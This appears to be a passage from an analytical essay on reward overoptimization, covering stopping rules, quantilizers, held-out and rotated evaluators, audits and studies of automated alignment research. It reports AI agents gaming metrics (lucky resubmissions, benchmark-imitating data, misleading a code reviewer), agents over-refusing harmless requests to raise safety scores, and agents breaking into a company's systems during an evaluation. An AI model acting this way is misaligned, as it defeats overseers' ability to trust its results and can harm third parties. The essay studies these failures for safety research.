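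Critics who expect a strong optimizer to find shared flaws were right about the lists, the long summaries, the empty assurances and the refusals to name capitals. But training could find several of these flaws without an enormous search, because a preference for length or a doubt about former states affects many outputs. The critics did not predict that using different seeds would by itself remove the decline across 12,500 answers. They can reply that the search was too short, but then the decline would have to appear at some larger pool, and no one has measured where.

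The theorem that almost every proxy is hackable is compatible with every row of the table, because it proves only that a harmful change exists. It did not predict when training would produce such a change, or that different pretraining would shrink the loss by two thirds.

Those who emphasize the shape of the errors expected results to vary, and the experiments help narrow down which shape matters. Very large errors cannot explain the collapse against four language models, because the logarithm of a probability never exceeds zero, so no solution could receive an enormous reward. The jury's rewards were also bounded. In both cases the errors depended on the content of the answers, and the same content affected several evaluators. This fits Kwa and colleagues' finding that reward models' scores looked mostly light-tailed, and their suspicion that dependence between error and value causes the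 overoptimization. Dependence also explains why different pretraining helps only in part. It makes some errors differ between ensemble members, but does not remove those that come from the preference data.

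## Whether delaying failure is enough

Each independent proxy can add about 10 bits to the search needed to fool a panel, but accuracy still collapsed late in training against a panel of four language models. Critics conclude that extra proxies only delay the point at which the score and the true value diverge. Supporters reply that a delay is enough if optimization stops before that point.

The critics argue that patching a reward must fail as optimization grows without limit. Developers usually repair a reward after a model has exploited it, by adding a stricter test, a learned judge or a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. The repaired reward is still a proxy, and training still pushes the model to maximize it. Longer tasks allow more actions and so more exploits, and developers use more computing power for optimization each year while closing exploits largely by hand. Training the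 judge against the model could help both improve at the same pace. But the model gets a new score for everything it produces, while the judge can learn which scores are wrong only from labels that ultimately come from people.

That limit may be very far away, and many current failures have simpler causes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. A language-model judge could easily have recognized that this was wrong. But the agents apparently lacked files that their task required, had no way to report the problem and worked with little monitoring. Better design could prevent failures like this without making the reward perfect. Developers would only need to make cheating harder than doing the task properly for as long as optimization continues. They then need a way to know when to stop, or a limit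 that holds even if they don't stop.

### Stopping before the true value can fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule from the geometry that Skalse and colleagues used, in which policies are points and rewards are directions. Each point represents a policy's visit counts, and because probabilities cannot fall below zero, the possible points form a solid with flat faces. Training first moves the policy roughly in the direction in which the proxy rises fastest. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it, which may raise the proxy but lower the true reward. Each further turn takes the policy in a direction that matches the proxy less well, so this risk grows as training continues.

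Suppose the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, and the current training step makes an angle φ with the proxy. The angle between the step and the true reward is then at most φ + θ. While that sum is below 90°, the step cannot lower the true return. A developer can calculate φ, because the proxy's gain per unit of distance moved equals its highest possible rate times cos φ. Training should therefore stop before the first step for which

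gain in proxy return / distance moved in visit counts < highest possible rate × sin θ.

If θ is 30°, for example, training stops once the proxy is rising at less than half its highest possible rate. Training further would lower at least one reward function within θ of the proxy, so no rule that stops later could protect them all.

A panel can postpone this stopping point by reducing θ. The mean of k proxies has a sin θ of 1/√(k+1) if their errors are independent and vary as much as the true value does. Training can continue until the proxy's rate of gain falls to 71 percent of its maximum with one proxy, 45 percent with four and 24 percent with sixteen. If the errors have a correlation of 0.39, the threshold never drops below 53 percent, however many proxies the developer adds.

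Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated decision problems. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of their experiments. The rule prevented every decline, but stopping early also lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops optimization as soon as any reward function within θ would fall, even if most of the others, possibly including the true one, would keep rising.

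The guarantee also requires an upper limit on θ. Setting the limit too high only makes training stop early, but if it is too low, the outcome can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest comparing the proxy with an expensive measure of the true reward, such as expert judgement. But a comparison on ordinary outputs can miss errors in the outputs that optimization later produces. The method must also estimate how often a policy visits each state, and for large systems these estimates may be noisy and require a lot of computation.

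### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, don't require knowing how accurate the proxy is. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of outputs that the developer trusts, such as the outputs of a model before further training. It ranks the outputs by score and samples at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, it could draw 1,000 outputs, keep the 10 with the highest scores and return one of them at random.

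This procedure makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. Expected harm is the sum of each output's harm weighted by its probability, so if harm is never negative, its expected value also rises by a factor of at most 1/q. The bound covers harms that nobody thought to measure, and it holds however bad the proxy is. No other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher average score.

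Suppose one output in a million from the trusted distribution is disastrous. With q = 0.01, the chance of returning a disastrous output is at most 1 in 10,000. If all the proxies greatly overrate such outputs, a search that keeps the highest-scoring of a million candidates returns one 63 percent of the time.

A quantilizer's performance still depends on q. In the earlier case with one badly overrated answer in 1,000, choosing the best of 1,000 lowered the average true value from 0.50 to −0.26. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 raises the average to 0.80, because the overrated answers make up only a tenth of the top 1 percent. With q = 0.001, it would return only overrated answers.

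Best-of-N makes any output at most N times as likely, so keeping the best of 100 gives the same protection as q = 0.01. A KL penalty does not limit how much more likely a single output can become, which is why it can fail when errors are heavy-tailed.

Adding proxies does not change the 1/q bound, but it lets a developer reach the same quality with a larger and therefore safer q. The table uses the million-candidate example's assumption that the true value and the independent errors are all standard normal.

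| Proxies | Average V at q = 0.01 | q needed for an average V of 1.88 | Largest possible rise in expected cost at that q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.88 | 1.0% | 100 times |
| 4 | 2.38 | 4.5% | 22 times |
| 16 | 2.59 | 6.6% | 15 times |
| Perfect measurement | 2.67 | 7.5% | 13 times |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few proxies. Independent proxies may also keep many disastrous outputs out of the top fraction, which would make the real risk lower than the bound. If the proxies share a flaw that puts all the disastrous outputs in the top fraction, the risk reaches the bound but cannot exceed it.

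These guarantees depend on how safe the trusted distribution is. If one in 1,000 of its outputs is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may return a disastrous output one time in ten. Risk also accumulates with use. If each output has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, a million outputs would include about 100 disasters. If a system quantilizes each of five consecutive actions separately, a particular sequence can become 100⁵, or 10 billion, times as likely as under the trusted distribution. To choose q, a developer has to know roughly how rare disasters are under that distribution, which can be as hard to find out as the proxy's errors. This may be one reason developers have rarely adopted quantilizers.

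### Held-out and replaced evaluators

A more common precaution is to keep one evaluator out of the optimization and watch for its score to stop rising. Wahi reports that in a production system, a change to a model's instructions raised a judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The model had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. Its precision in identifying defects, measured separately, did not change, which showed that the improvement was only apparent.

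A held-out evaluator provides this protection only while its scores do not affect which outputs or models the developer keeps. Suppose a developer tries many training methods, all of which produce models with a true accuracy of 70 percent, and scores each model on a held-out test of 200 questions. Each model's measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points, so the highest of several scores will usually exceed 70 percent. For simplicity, the table treats the models' sampling errors as independent. Its last column covers a separate case in which one method in 20 exploits a flaw in the test and so gets the top score.

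| Methods tested | Average best score if all are equally good | Chance that the winner exploits the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 5% |
| 10 | 75% | 40% |
| 150 | 79% | more than 99.9% |

With 150 methods, luck alone adds about 9 points to the best score. A larger test would shrink that error but not remove the flaw. No method trained on the held-out questions, but choosing the one with the best held-out score still favoured whatever raised that score, as training on the questions would have. The developer then needs another evaluator to score the winner.

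Using a held-out score sparingly keeps it informative for longer. If a developer uses it only to choose among 20 saved versions of one model, that choice applies at most 4.3 bits of selection to the score.

Developers can also replace evaluators over time. Suppose each evaluator has its own flaw, and one revision in 1,000 exploits it. A search that makes 2,000 revisions against one evaluator has an 86 percent chance of finding its flaw. If the search instead makes 200 revisions against each of ten evaluators in turn, the chance is 18 percent for each evaluator. The chance of exploiting at least one is still 86 percent, but an exploit is no longer rewarded once its evaluator is retired, so later training may remove it. An exploit of a flaw that all ten share would still be rewarded after each replacement.

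Replacing an evaluator also gives the optimizer a new target. Wahi distinguishes adaptation to a fixed evaluator from co-adaptation, in which developers repair the evaluator and the model then adapts to the repair. A defence against one may not work against the other. Developers could make adaptation harder by picking evaluators at random from a large and varied pool, or by keeping a library of known exploits for later evaluators to check.

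Random audits with a slower, more reliable evaluator offer another check. If a developer audits one output in 100, an exploit that appears in 300 outputs has about a 5 percent chance of escaping every audit, while one that appears once has a 99 percent chance. Audits can therefore reveal a repeated exploit before it becomes more common, but they offer little protection against a single disastrous output.

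### Automated alignment research

Automated alignment research is a practical test of these precautions. AI agents propose ways to make models safer, try them and keep those that score best on safety metrics. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026; also on Anthropic's website as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*) covers ten problems, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method could train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.

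The agents optimized three to five safety benchmarks per problem, and the researchers held out one more. Three further benchmarks checked for a loss of general ability. For each safety benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score).

The aggregate was the geometric mean of these shares. A weak result lowers the geometric mean more than it lowers the ordinary mean, but less than it lowers the minimum. For example, shares of 80, 80 and 10 percent have an ordinary mean of 57 percent, a geometric mean of 40 percent and a minimum of 10 percent. If any share was zero or negative, the aggregate was zero.

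On all ten problems, the method with the highest aggregate score also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Using several benchmarks seems to have been important for this. One team optimized a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the data it processes. Its best method achieved 71 percent of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but −12 and 2 percent on two related benchmarks the team had not optimized. Three teams that each optimized a single benchmark for disguised harmful requests also made almost no progress on average on the benchmarks they had not seen.

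Chen and colleagues then used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further. They therefore treated it as a validation set and used Petri, an auditing tool, for the final test. In Petri, an auditor model generates scenarios meant to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model rates the result. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every problem and conversation length. The auditor and judge were both Claude models, like the agents, so they may have shared some of the agents' errors.

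For two problems, the researchers also audited four methods from different parts of the ranking. On a scale where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception, compared with 5.4 for a method near the middle of the ranking and 5.7 for the winner. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Most of the audited improvement had come by the middle of the ranking. The rise from 5.4 to 5.7 for deception is within the margin of error, so it does not establish a turning point. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may have been unable to produce further improvement, that the small models may have been near the safest behaviour they could reach, or that returns may have been slowing.

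### Counting the methods tried

The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total, and each reported winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The thirty minutes of training covers only the optimization that produced one model, but the researchers also selected among the models. Choosing the best of 150 methods adds about 7 bits of selection, just as choosing the best of 150 answers would. Counting only the training time would therefore understate the total optimization.

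The search may have applied more than 7 bits of selection, because the agents shared a ranking and copies of each other's code and could build on earlier successes instead of sampling blindly. When Chen and colleagues removed this sharing in one experiment on flattery, the best score fell from 23 to 17 percent, although they ran each condition only once. They selected much less on the held-out benchmark, since choosing among the top three methods applies less than 2 bits.

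The number of measurements also affects comparisons with people. The best automated method beat the best human proposal on all seven problems for which researchers submitted ideas. But the 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the highest of many noisy measurements. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

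Some agents exploited the noise deliberately. A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4 percent) as cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, the agent used training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its code. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one flagged method, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its problem, and none became a reported winner. These figures cover only cheating the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection.

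Other exploits broke no rules. In a larger experiment, twelve agents spent a week improving a 32-billion-parameter model on ten safety measures. The highest-scoring submission beat the eventual winner on nine of them, but it refused too many harmless requests. Refusing more requests improves most safety scores together, so using ten measures gave little protection. A separate limit on needless refusals did protect against this exploit, and it accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections.

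The search then selected a winner with a refusal rating of 1.047, above the limit of 1.024. That winner passed only because the margin of error reached down to the limit. The winner of a similar experiment with a 72-billion-parameter model passed the same way. In the main study, all ten winners scored lower on following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The check on general ability could not reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

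In the larger experiments, the agents optimized Petri's ratings directly, so those ratings no longer provided an independent test. The same was true when Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best one raised the early version's alignment score on Petri to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This may be real progress, but confirming it would require an evaluator that did not guide the search.

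Researchers on an earlier Anthropic project concluded that the main bottleneck in automated alignment research is now finding metrics that agents can optimize without overfitting. Their agents had also gamed the metrics in unanticipated ways. In case studies by the organization Arcadia Impact, described in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, agents told to raise a score sometimes cheated brazenly, and it was hard to predict when they would. Each run also produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes full of jargon, and researchers who read them often got the wrong impression.

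All these projects had scores to optimize, but much of alignment research has no reliable score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that such research could produce convincing results containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then believe they had aligned the next model when they had not, with no falling score to signal that they should stop.
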